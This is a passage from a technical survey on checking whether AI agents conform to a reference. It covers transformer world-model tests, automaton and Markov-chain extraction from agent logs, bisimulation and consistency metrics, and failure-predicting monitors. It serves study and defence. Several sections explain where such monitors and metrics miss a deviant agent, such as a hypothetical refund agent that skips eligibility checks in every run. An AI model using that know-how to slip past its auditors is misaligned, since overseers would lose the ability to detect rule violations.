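Changing one direction in a hundred made almost a third of the shortest-route model's rides fail. When 75% of directions were replaced, always with the valid direction that the model ranked lowest, the random-walk model's share of successful rides fell to 0.51.

A system that produces valid next steps may therefore still disagree with its reference. A test on ordinary runs mostly visits situations that resemble the training data, so errors elsewhere barely affect the average. To create the equivalent of a detour for an AI agent, an auditor can make a tool return an error or an unexpected result, then check whether the rest of the run conforms.

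Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Two models had comparable scores on the next-step and probe tests, but the one trained on championship games failed as soon as detours began, while the one trained on synthetic games still played almost perfectly.

Vafa and colleagues also gave eight general-purpose language models puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement, but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53 across the eight models. The models are now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems.

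### What later work found

Some of the taxi model's weakness came from too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained for six passes over the same random walks instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. They also compared the standard objective with three alternatives. Two, multi-token prediction and a variant called JTP, train the network to predict several future tokens. The third, their own NextLat, trains the network to predict its next internal state from its current one and the next token.

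| Training objective | Valid next step | Compression | Valid rides with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token prediction | 100% | 0.64 | 95% |
| JTP | 100% | 0.32 | 87% |
| NextLat | 100% | 0.71 | 95% |

The next-step test again did not distinguish the models. Compression did not reliably predict robustness either. JTP had half the compression of the standard model but handled detours slightly better, so an auditor who cares about detours should test them directly.

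Predicting further ahead can also teach a model transitions that don't exist. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a tiny model on two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to predict two steps ahead strengthened the transition from A to D, which never occurred in the data. Their remedy also trains the network's predicted internal states to match the states it actually reaches along the route. On the taxi data, it improved compression and robustness to detours.

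In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate street map inside a random-walk model, disputing the conclusion of Vafa and colleagues. Vafa's group had reconstructed a map from the model's routes and taken its impossible streets as evidence that the internal map was incoherent. Beckmann's group could tell from the network's activations whether the taxi was at a given intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they inserted the internal representation of an intersection, followed by a direction, the correct next intersection showed the largest increase for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

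According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model goes wrong when it loses track of its position on this map. Its representations of 4,516 intersections overlap in a small part of its internal space. Late in a long ride and far from the destination, the signal for the true position weakens, and the representation of a different intersection can become stronger. This often causes no immediate error, because intersections with the same valid directions have similar representations, so a direction chosen for the wrong intersection is also valid at the right one. This helps explain how a model can lose its position and still pass a next-step test.

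Beckmann and colleagues also showed that the compression score depends heavily on the test conditions. In each of 146 pairs of routes, the network's activations identified the correct shared intersection after both routes, even though 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The original score of 0.50 therefore partly reflects the length of the test rides. An invalid turn still departs from the reference, however good the internal map is, but the right repair may be a stronger position signal, which reduced invalid turns in their experiments, rather than a better map.

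The two metrics can also be applied to a network's internal activations. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) defines compression for two prompts as the number of neurons active for both, divided by the number active for either. Compression should be near 1 for prompts that lead to the same state. Distinction, which is used for prompts that lead to different states, is 1 minus the same ratio.

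### Extracting an automaton from a neural network

The experiments so far test a trained model directly against a known automaton. Another approach is to extract an automaton from the model and check whether it matches the known one.

Exact extraction fails because L*, the active learning algorithm described earlier, needs a finite number of different answers to sort sequences into states. A language model's answer is a probability for every token, and almost any change to the preceding text shifts these probabilities a little, so every sequence looks like a new state. Recurrent networks, an older design that updates an internal state after each token, can reach an unlimited number of states. A transformer's input has a limited length, so the number of possible inputs is finite but far too large to explore. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens already allows about 2.5 billion two-token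 prompts.

The tolerance that Weiss and colleagues added to L* avoids this problem. Two next-token distributions count as equal if no token's probability differs by more than t, usually 0.1. They compared next-token probabilities rather than the probabilities of whole sequences because long sequences have probabilities so small that any two would differ by less than t.

In tests on ten recurrent networks trained on small known automata, the method recovered the exact structure every time. Three of these automata, with nine, five and four states, require memory of the whole sequence. For these three, the passive algorithm Alergia produced models with 56, 25 and 47 states from 500,000 samples. Alergia's predictions were still nearly as good as the method's, so accurate predictions do not show that an inferred model has the right structure.

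Results were much weaker for most of the languages from a prediction competition, which included natural text, software and biological sequences. For one language with 60 tokens, the extracted automaton had 5,000 states, but its most likely next token differed from the network's 59% of the time. A simple table based on the last four tokens differed from the network only 29% of the time.

A tolerance applied to each token separately can also conceal large differences. Suppose two distributions are each uniform over ten tokens, with no tokens in common. No token's probability differs by more than 0.1, so the distributions count as equal under a tolerance of 0.1, although their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. With t = 0.1, Weiss and colleagues obtained a one-state automaton for a competition language with 20 tokens, and its top prediction was wrong 38% of the time. A run with t =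 0.05 and no cutoffs for rare sequences produced an automaton with 152 states and an error of 9%.

### Why "close enough" is not transitive

With a tolerance of 0.15, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 count as close, as do 0.5 and 0.6, but 0.4 and 0.6 do not. The result of merging close states can therefore depend on which ones the algorithm groups together.

Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, give an example with three states, which continue with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6:

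| Grouping | States in the result |
|---|---|
| All separate | 3 |
| 0.4 with 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 with 0.6 | 2 |

Grouping 0.4 with 0.5 doesn't make the inferred model smaller, because the next event takes these two states to different groups and the algorithm must then separate them. All three groupings are within the tolerance, so two analysts with the same data and settings could report models of different sizes.

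*Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2022) avoids this choice through quantization. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and treats two distributions as equivalent if every token's probability falls in the same interval in both. With κ = 5, for example, 0.45 and 0.55 both fall between 0.4 and 0.6. This relation is transitive, so each sequence belongs to exactly one group and the grouping is unique. Equivalent distributions never differ by more than 1/κ on any token. The disadvantage is that 0.399 and 0.401 count as different because they lie on opposite sides of the boundary at 0.4.

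In tests on randomly generated automata, their algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than one that grouped states by tolerance. Their algorithm is guaranteed to finish if the system it queries is a finite automaton, but a neural network may not be equivalent to one.

Carrasco and his coauthors show that this can fail badly even for a very simple system. Their language model has a single token, whose probability is 0.4 at certain positions and 0.6 everywhere else. The gaps between these positions keep growing, so the pattern never repeats. A one-state automaton that always gives 0.5 is within 0.15 of the model at every step. But an algorithm that groups sequences by comparing them with each other would need infinitely many groups, so it cannot find this automaton. Quantization with seven intervals, which is fine enough to guarantee a tolerance of 0.15, fails for the same reason. With three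 intervals, 0.4 and 0.6 fall in the same interval and one state is enough, but the guaranteed tolerance is only one third.

### Extraction from a constrained GPT-2

Restricting what a language model can write makes extraction more practical. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning*, combined GPT-2 with a guide, an automaton that lists the permitted symbols at each point. In one experiment, they also kept only the two most likely permitted symbols and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. Most sequences then have zero probability, and their algorithm saves time by skipping them. On random automata with about 1,000 states, skipping these sequences made the algorithm roughly 24 times as fast as a standard version.

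They used this setup to study gender bias. The guide allowed "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in", followed by one of ten fields. They extracted an automaton under two settings of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens:

| Text so far | Space added before each word | No space added |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
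| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

With the added space, "medicine" is a single token. Without it, the tokenizer splits the word into "med", "ic" and "ine", and the probability of the word is the product of three probabilities. This setting changed the results more than switching "man" to "woman" did. The tokenizer is part of the abstraction function here, so an auditor would need to use the same setting as the deployed system.

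The figures also don't measure how often GPT-2 would write these words without constraints. The probability of 0.57 for "medicine" is relative to "engineering" alone, after the guide and the two-symbol limit had removed every other option.

Another experiment tested whether an extracted automaton behaves like the constrained model. The guide allowed only numbers between 0 and 1, written digit by digit. The researchers drew 10,000 numbers from the constrained GPT-2 and 10,000 from the automaton. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, found no significant difference (p = 0.86). With samples of this size, the test would usually detect a gap of three percentage points.

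The match was worse when the guide allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which contain several digits. The two distributions looked alike when Carrasco and colleagues sorted the numbers into ten bins (p = 0.76), but differed clearly when they used 20 bins or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The automaton reproduced the rough distribution but not its details, even though the task was still only to write a number.

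### From known automata to open-ended text

When the correct automaton is known, researchers can count errors exactly, choose situations that rarely occur in training, and check whether an inferred model has the right structure. They can also find out which tests miss known errors, as the next-step test did for the taxi models. Auditors can therefore use these experiments to test their methods before applying them to a deployed agent.

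Error rates from these experiments are unlikely to carry over to general language models. The taxi networks learned a single task from scratch, and every sequence in their training data was valid. A general model learns from text that was written for many purposes and contains many mistakes, and developers then train it further to follow instructions.

The metrics also depend on a clear division between valid and invalid continuations. Vafa and colleagues name the restriction to deterministic finite automata as their main limitation. They expect the ideas of compression and distinction to extend to richer settings but leave that to future work. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) argues that even an extension to probabilistic automata would miss open-ended tasks, which have no unique correct answer. It proposes testing whether a model assigns similar probabilities to responses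 when the user's underlying intent is the same.

"Please refund my order" and "I'd like my money back" express the same intent, but many replies to either would be acceptable. Deciding whether two longer conversations have reached the same state also takes judgment. For example, one customer may have mentioned a damaged parcel and another only a change of mind, and the shop's policy might treat these cases differently.

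The compression test is easier to apply to an agent's tool calls. An auditor could give the agent two differently worded requests about orders with the same status and check whether it makes the same calls with similar probabilities. The written procedure would have to specify which facts may affect the decision, so that the auditor can tell an inconsistency from a justified difference.

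## Experiments with bisimulation distances on trained policies

The bisimulation metric compares two systems state by state, so computing it requires each system's states and the probabilities of moving between them. A neural network provides neither, so researchers have either replaced the network with a small model whose distance from the real system they can bound, or estimated the distance from samples. Most of their experiments use simulated control tasks and policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). Researchers have only recently begun to study language-model agents in this way.

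### Distilling a policy into a small model

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) trains further networks to build a small model around an already trained policy. An encoder turns each observation, such as the position and speed of a cart, into a string of 9 to 14 bits, and each possible string is one state of the model. Other networks predict the reward and the next string. A new policy learns to imitate the original from the string alone. Some bits hold labels such as "unsafe angle", so the model always labels states correctly.

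Two "local losses" measure the model's errors. L_R is the average error in the predicted reward. L_P is the average Kantorovich distance between the predicted next state and the encoded state that actually follows. An analyst can estimate upper limits for both from samples. The average bisimulation distance between a real state and its counterpart in the model is then at most

(L_R + γ · L_P) / (1 − γ)

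Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for errors at all later steps. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies the losses by 100. Delgrange and colleagues report losses for five standard tasks, which give these bounds:

| Task | States in the model | L_R | L_P | Bound on the distance | Measured difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 40 | 3.7 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 39 | 2.8 |
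| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 68 | 2.2 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 15 | 0.04 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 56 | 4.3 |

These bounds all exceed 1, the most that two probabilities can differ, so they don't constrain the chance of a failure. A bound of 0.05 would require losses about 300 times smaller than those for LunarLander, the best case.

The last column is more encouraging. It compares the new policy's discounted reward in the real environment with the model's prediction, on a scale from −50 to 50. The models seem much better than the bounds can prove, but the comparison covers only the start of each task. For each task, Delgrange and colleagues also selected the policy with the best trade-off between performance and losses.

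In plots of the average return over 30 episodes, the distilled policies recovered the original performance and sometimes exceeded it. The paper does not give a figure for any loss. Policies that were very sensitive to noise, as in robotics simulations, were hard to distill.

A finite model also let them calculate the chance of failure, which ranged from 0 for MountainCar to 7% for LunarLander. These figures are discounted. In every task except CartPole, a failure counts only when the episode ends, and after 200 steps it would have 13% of its full weight. The true failure rates in the models may therefore be considerably higher.

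The guarantee applies to the distilled policy, so an operator who relies on it must deploy that policy instead of the original. This is practical for a pendulum, but a policy that takes only 14 bits as input could not replace a language model. The guarantee is also weak for states the policy rarely visits. For two real states that share a string, the bound is multiplied by 1/p₁ + 1/p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of visits that go to each state. If each state accounts for 0.1% of visits, the bound becomes 2,000 times as large.

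### Estimating the distance from samples

*Distances for Markov chains from sample streams* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the metric without a transition model. Its algorithm, SOMCOT, needs only observed transitions from both systems and a mismatch score for each pair of states. It keeps a table of how often two side-by-side runs would occupy each pair of states and move to each next pair. At every iteration, it draws one transition from each system and adjusts the table to reduce the total mismatch. Penalties discourage tables that are inconsistent with the samples or that make one system's transitions depend on the other's future states. The final estimate uses the average of all the tables.

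For systems with n and m states, the estimate is within ε of the true distance, with high probability, after a number of iterations proportional to

n · m · (n + m) / ((1 − γ)² · ε²)

Ignoring constant factors, two five-state refund models would need about 10 million transitions each to reach an error of 0.1 with γ = 0.95. Two 42-state models would need about 6 billion each.

In practice, smaller samples gave useful results. In one test, Calo and colleagues compared a ten-state random walk with a 50-state copy that contained irrelevant noise. With up to 100,000 samples, SOMCOT identified which of the 50 states corresponded to each of the ten. In another test, they used a neural network policy trained to balance a pendulum. They divided the continuous states into bins and varied gravity in the simulator while keeping the policy fixed. The estimated distance was smallest at the true value of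 9.8 and grew as gravity got further from that value.

SOMCOT's estimates are better for ranking systems than for measuring the distances between them. Across 72 random walks, they reproduced the overall pattern of distances, but the individual values were not very accurate. The results also depend on learning rates that are hard to tune, and a poor choice can cause SOMCOT to grossly underestimate the distance. For an auditor, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate because a faulty agent would appear to conform. All the tests used independently sampled transitions, whereas successive steps in an agent's log depend on one another.

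Daca and colleagues found that ordinary runs are not enough to estimate bisimulation distances when the tester sees only labels. SOMCOT can estimate them from ordinary runs because it uses samples of the full state. It can therefore distinguish agent P from agent Q if the samples show that Q has decided before the eligibility check, but not if they contain only event labels.

In a 2026 follow-up, Calo and colleagues use the metric to adjust a model until it matches a reference process. The same method can train a policy to imitate an expert whose states are visible but whose actions are not. Their tests used 5 to 25 states, and they put the current limit at a few hundred states because memory use grows with n² · m².

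### Different behavior at distance zero

Many learning methods use a simpler, on-policy version of the metric, which Castro introduced in 2020. It considers only the actions that the policy takes:

d(s, s′) = |r(s) − r(s′)| + γ · K(P(s), P(s′))

Here r(s) is the policy's average reward in state s, and P(s) is its distribution over next states.

*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this distance can be zero even when the policy behaves differently in the two states. In the paper's example, each state has one action with reward 0 and one with reward 1, and the policy chooses between them with equal probability. The rewarded action differs between the states, but the average reward is ½ in both, and the metric measures no difference in what follows.

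A distance of zero is right if we only want to know the policy's expected reward, but wrong for conformance. If the reward is the amount paid out, an agent that gives every customer $25 is at distance zero from one that gives half of them $50 and the rest nothing. The metric for labeled Markov chains avoids this problem as long as the two kinds of payment have different labels. Besides giving the value bound described earlier, metrics that compare states action by action limit the error from merging similar states, according to *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026).

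Zhang and colleagues propose averaging the reward difference over all pairs of actions, instead of taking the difference between the two average rewards. In their example, the immediate difference becomes ½. They also pair the next states independently and prove that the new distance still bounds differences in the policy's value.

This repair creates another problem for auditors, because a policy that acts at random is no longer at distance zero from itself. Suppose a refund has reward 1 and a refusal has reward 0, and the reference refunds 60% of orders. An agent that follows the reference exactly disagrees with it in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of independent pairs. An agent that always refunds disagrees in only 40%, so it appears closer to the reference than an exact copy.

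Zhang and colleagues tested the repair on nine simulated control tasks and three robot-arm tasks, and report that it improved the learned policies. Those tests measured reward, so they don't show how well the distance detects differences in behavior. The original on-policy version remains in use, for example in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026). *BiPACE* (2026) uses a related distance to train language-model agents, estimating it from the model's hidden states.

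### Recursive Semantic Divergence for language-model agents

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, make use of the nonzero self-distance. If two independent runs from the same point often differ, the agent is inconsistent, and the self-distance measures by how much. They adapt the on-policy metric as follows:

| Part of the metric | Reinforcement learning | Recursive Semantic Divergence (RSD) |
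|---|---|---|
| State | Situation in the environment | All messages, tool calls and tool results so far |
| Immediate difference | Difference in reward | Disagreement between two actions |
| Comparison of futures | Cheapest matching | Two independent runs, step by step |
| Starting points | Two states | The same history twice |

A language model, GPT-4.1, scores two actions as equivalent (0), contradictory (1) or neither (½). RSD is the expected sum of these scores over a pair of runs, with the score at step t multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.8, it lies between 0 and 5. A small network learns to predict RSD from the history, so scoring a new situation requires no extra runs.

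Abichandani and colleagues then trained agents to reduce their predicted RSD. They used τ²-bench, where agents handle airline customer service, and ToolSandbox, which includes calendar and web search tasks. To measure consistency, they calculated how quickly each run made progress, then divided the standard deviation across eight runs of a task by the mean:

| Benchmark | Model | Variation before | Variation after |
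|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| τ²-bench | Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| τ²-bench | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| τ²-bench | Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| τ²-bench | Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Variation fell in seven of the eight cases, but these are small models, and the Qwen-2.5 tests covered at most eight tasks per benchmark. The measure divides the standard deviation by the mean, so it also falls when an agent simply makes more progress. In the one case where it rose, training had made the agent fail more consistently. Average progress on one task dropped from 0.375 to 0.125, so relative variation rose even though the standard deviation fell.

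RSD for Qwen-2.5-7B, a direct measure of disagreement, fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox but stayed at about 0.87 on τ²-bench.

GPT-4.1 was fairly reliable as a judge of tool calls. It labeled 97.6% of identical calls as equivalent and 93.9% of calls to the same tool with different arguments as contradictory. It also labeled every pair of calls to different tools as contradictory, which is a problem when the order of steps doesn't matter. If one run books a hotel and then a flight, and another does the reverse, RSD counts two contradictions, while a Petri net that allows either order would accept both runs.

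### Which guarantees survive

RSD keeps some of the original metric's mathematical properties, including that its recursion has exactly one solution. If RSD is 0.1 at some point in a conversation, two independently sampled next actions contradict each other with probability at most 10%, and at least 80% of the agent's possible next actions, weighted by probability, are equivalent to one another. The result about equivalent actions requires an RSD below ¼, but the lowest average that Abichandani and colleagues report is 0.317. It also assumes that equivalence is transitive, but a language model's judgments of equivalence may not be.

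Another theorem shows that when γ = 0.8, judging errors can change the score by at most five times the worst error on any single pair of actions. But GPT-4.1 labeled 2.3% of pairs of identical calls as contradictory, so the worst error is 1 and the limit is 5, which is the whole range of the score.

Without the reward, RSD no longer bounds differences in value. A distance of zero in the original metric means that two systems are bisimilar, but in RSD it means that an agent behaves consistently across runs. A refund agent that skipped the eligibility check in every run could therefore score zero. Because RSD measures consistency, an auditor still needs a reference model to check conformance.

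### Assumptions that fail for deployed language models

These methods assume that the analyst knows the system's state. Delgrange and colleagues encode a few physical measurements that describe the situation fully, and SOMCOT needs data in which the same states recur many times. A language model's conversation history almost never repeats exactly, and it may leave out things that affect the outcome, such as the contents of a database. Event labels do repeat, but they can hide the difference between P and Q.

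A reward-based distance also needs a reward that means the same thing in both systems. A deployed language model has no agreed reward, and the choice of reward can determine the result. If the shop used customer satisfaction as the reward, a refund without a check might score as well as one with a check, and the distance might miss the violation. Calo and colleagues describe the penalty for a mismatch as one of the method's modeling assumptions, so an auditor should justify the penalty before looking at the results.

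Finally, most of the comparisons assume a fixed environment. Delgrange and colleagues measured their losses in the simulator where they trained the policy, and the losses could be much larger elsewhere. In the pendulum test, the distance grew because gravity changed, although the policy stayed the same. Similarly, a shop's agent could move away from the reference because customers started making different requests. The metric of Tao and colleagues allows the two environments to differ, but the analyst must know the rewards and transition probabilities in both. An auditor could instead run the agent and a reference agent with the same simulated customers. Any difference beyond chance would then come from the agents, but it might not match the difference with real customers.

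## Automata and Markov chains inferred from language-model agents

Researchers can infer small automata and Markov chains from the logs of language-model agents because event labels repeat even when the conversations differ. Cho and colleagues did this with about 32,000 traces from twelve public datasets covering coding, web browsing, desktop and phone control, customer service and teams of agents. For each dataset, they built an automaton from 80% of the traces and tested it on the other 20%.

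### Merging by last activity

The method starts from the same prefix tree as Alergia, but it merges all nodes that end in the same event. In the refund log's tree, LR, LCR and LCRR all end in a refund, so they become a single refund state. The eleven nodes shrink to six states, one for each of the five labels plus a starting state. There is always one more state than there are labels, so the twelve datasets, with 6 to 42 labels, gave automata of 7 to 43 states. Alergia gave up to six times as many states on the same data.

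The method is fast and has no settings to tune, but each state records only the most recent event. Suppose the refund agent also reads the shop's refund policy (V), either before or after the eligibility check, and the log contains only the correct runs LVCRN and LCVRN. V follows L in one run and R follows V in the other, so the automaton also accepts LVRN, in which the agent issues a refund without checking eligibility. If the agent later produced this run, replaying it on the automaton would show no deviation.

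Cho and colleagues altered real traces to test how much the automata allow. The automata rejected all random sequences of labels and at least 99.9% of shuffled traces, but long shuffled traces are easy to reject because they almost always contain some pair of events that never occurred together. Removing a single event is a harder test and more closely resembles an agent skipping a check. The automata for two coding agents rejected 97% and 98% of these traces, but the automaton for telecom customer service rejected only 61%.

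### How many traces the automaton needs

With too few traces, the automaton will lack some of the transitions that the agent can make. Suppose there are r transitions and each appears in a random trace with probability at least p. The chance that N independent traces all miss a particular transition is at most (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that they miss any transition is at most r times as large. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

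N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ)

For SWE-agent, which fixes reported software bugs, Cho and colleagues set r = 51, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which gives a minimum of 693 traces. They had 1,600 for training. The refund agent's automaton has eight transitions, and the rarest, from one refund to another, appeared in 2% of runs. With r = 8, p = 0.02 and the same δ, the minimum is 254 traces, so 100 runs are too few for the guarantee.

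The bound doesn't cover transitions that occur in fewer than 1% of SWE-agent's runs, and these may include the most serious violations. It also requires only one sighting, although the method's filter usually deletes transitions that occurred only once. Requiring two would raise the figure from 693 to about 920.

In the experiments, the SWE-agent automaton reached a fitness of 0.99 after 240 traces, but it was still incomplete and kept gaining new states until about 1,200 traces.

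### One automaton for four models

Fitness in this study is the share of events for which the automaton has a matching arrow. The three τ²-bench datasets (airline, retail and telecom customer service) contain runs of the same tasks by four older models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each domain, one automaton built from all four models' traces had a fitness of 1.000 for every model. Cho and colleagues conclude that an agent's tools, tasks and prompts shape the structure of its behavior more than the language model does.

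The pooled result is weak evidence that the models behave similarly, because the pooled automaton includes transitions from every model. A stricter test is to build an automaton from one model's runs and replay the other models' runs on it. Average fitness was then 0.962 for airline, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so the models behaved similarly, though between 1% and 4% of events had no matching transition.

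The surrounding software guarantees some of this similarity because it offers every model the same tools and returns a result after each tool call. In the retail data, for example, a tool result followed every request for order details, and any model connected to this software would produce the same pair of events.

To show that the tools and prompts matter more than the model, researchers would also need to vary them while keeping the model fixed. Cho and colleagues replayed traces from one dataset on another dataset's automaton, which gave fitness between 0 and 0.51, but those datasets also differ in their tasks and labels. The conclusion is plausible for τ²-bench, but the study doesn't separate the two effects.

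If the conclusion is right, an auditor could not rely on this kind of fitness score to detect that a provider had replaced one model with another. The score is also a poor measure of conformance. An automaton built from the refund log replays all 100 runs with a fitness of 1.000, including the ten faulty ones, because it includes the faulty transitions from that log.

### Predicting which runs fail

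Cho and colleagues also tested whether the automata could predict which runs would fail at their task. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Fitness alone distinguished successful runs from failed ones about as well as chance (AUROC of about 0.50), since nearly every run had a fitness close to 1. On τ²-bench, automata built separately from successful and failed runs had the same structure. On SWE-agent they differed, with 9 states for successes and 25 for failures, but there were about five times as many failed runs, which gave rare events more chances to appear.

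Transition frequencies were more informative. The surprise of an event is −log₂ of its estimated probability in the current state, and the cross-entropy of a run is its average surprise per event. To estimate probabilities, the method adds one to every count, as the ProbGuard monitor does. In the refund log, 92 of 100 lookups led to a check and 8 led directly to a refund. With five possible labels, the estimated probabilities are 93/105 and 9/105, so a check has a surprise of 0.18 bits and an unchecked refund 3.54 bits.

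The researchers gave a classifier each run's average and highest surprise, along with three related figures. They added details for each state, such as how often the run visited it, how long the messages were and how many errors occurred. On the held-out runs, the classifier had these scores:

| Dataset | Task | States | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | Customer service | 43 | 0.941 |
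| WebArena | Web browsing | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | Mixed tasks, labeled safe or unsafe | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | Desktop control | 25 | 0.890 |
| τ²-bench airline | Customer service | 18 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 25 | 0.799 |
| τ²-bench retail | Customer service | 19 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | Desktop control | 27 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | Coding, synthetic data | 10 | 0.703 |

The automaton accounts for only part of these results. In a separate comparison on the telecom data, a small neural network scored 0.962 using only the frequency of each label, the length of the run and the variety of its events. Features based on the automaton's states raised this to 0.969. The gain was larger for AgentNet, from 0.878 to 0.920, and for retail, from 0.747 to 0.800.

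Some useful features are available only late in a run. For SWE-agent, the best sign of success was that the agent submitted its solution. A simpler classifier had an AUROC of 0.726 halfway through a run and 0.773 at the end.

A monitor that stopped SWE-agent when it seemed stuck in a loop was right in 85.9% of its alarms. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so a run that triggered an alarm was only slightly more likely to fail than the average run. With a stricter threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures.

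A classifier trained on one model's runs also did worse on another model's runs. Across τ²-bench, the average AUROC fell from 0.877 on the same model to 0.786 on a different one. The models failed in partly different ways, even where they shared most transitions.

ProbGuard scored between 0.53 and 0.72 on five of these datasets, lower than the new classifier on each. But Cho and colleagues had to run it without the handwritten safety facts it normally uses, so the comparison didn't test ProbGuard as designed.

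For an auditor, the main limitation is that surprise measures departure from the agent's usual behavior, not from a rule. If the refund agent skipped the check in nearly every run, an unchecked refund would have low surprise, and a run with a check would have high surprise.

### The precision of standard process miners

Cho and colleagues also tried three standard process-mining algorithms, which build Petri nets from logs. Across ten datasets, they report:

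| Algorithm | Fitness | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Miner | 0.05–0.63 | 0.00–0.33 |
| Heuristic Miner | 0.95–1.00 | 0.20–0.80 |
| Inductive Miner | About 1.00 | 0.10–0.46 |

The Alpha Miner could not handle irregular logs. The other two algorithms reproduced nearly all the observed behavior, but most of their nets, like the flower model, also allowed a lot of behavior that never occurred. Precision was highest, at 0.80, for the telecom agents, whose workflow was the most constrained. A net with a precision of 0.10 permits almost anything, so it is nearly useless for finding deviations.

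These figures are not comparable with the rejection rates for Cho and colleagues' own automata, because the two measure different things. An automaton rejects a shuffled trace if it finds a single pair of events it does not allow, while precision measures how much unobserved behavior the whole model allows.

### Testing whether a Markov chain fits

An automaton with transition frequencies is a Markov chain, which assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, test this assumption before using the chain. Their software, TraceToChain, groups similar steps into states automatically and adds two final states, success and failure. Let Q contain the probabilities of moving between the other states, and let S contain each state's probability of moving directly to success. The chance of success within d steps is then the starting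 state's entry in

(I + Q + Q² + … + Qᵈ⁻¹) · S

where I is the identity matrix. A developer could use this formula to estimate how much a larger step limit would help, without running the agent again.

TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two tests. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares how many steps successful runs took with the number the chain predicts. The Akaike information criterion then compares the chain with a second-order one, whose next state depends on the last two, and penalizes the second-order chain for its extra parameters.

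The researchers checked these tests on simulated logs. When the true system was a first-order Markov chain, TraceToChain accepted all 30 logs. When it was a second-order chain, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test missed the mismatch in all 15 logs, while the Akaike criterion detected it in all of them. A chain can therefore predict when runs succeed and still misrepresent the steps that lead to success.

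In the held-out experiment, Tran-Truong and Le simulated seven systems named after real agent frameworks. They fitted a Markov chain to 200 runs of each system and compared its predictions with another 200 runs. The predicted and observed chances of success within a given number of steps never differed by more than 0.053, and all seven chains passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With 200 test runs, sampling noise alone can produce a gap of this size.

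All of these runs came from true Markov chains with some added noise, so the experiment shows that the software can recover a chain when one exists, but not that real agents behave like Markov chains. Tran-Truong and Le acknowledge this and leave tests on real benchmark traces to future work.

Cho and colleagues' data suggest that agents differ in how much their next event depends on events before the latest one. For SWE-agent, knowing the last event leaves 1.06 bits of uncertainty about the next one, and knowing the last two leaves 0.80. For SWE-smith, the figures are 0.63 and 0.55. SWE-agent's next step therefore seems to depend on more than its latest event, so a Markov chain with one state per label could give misleading predictions for it.

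### Labels written by a language model

Fixed labeling rules work well when an agent calls named tools, but many agents type free-form commands and receive free-form text in return. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, leave the labeling to a language model, which works in three stages:

1. It reads the steps from all runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the responses they received.
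2. It merges categories that mean the same thing.
3. It goes through each run again and gives every step one action category and one response category from the final list.

Alergia then infers a Markov chain from the labeled runs. Labeling the response as well as the action can reveal differences that the tool name alone doesn't show. For the refund agent, a failed payment attempt would get a different label from a successful one.

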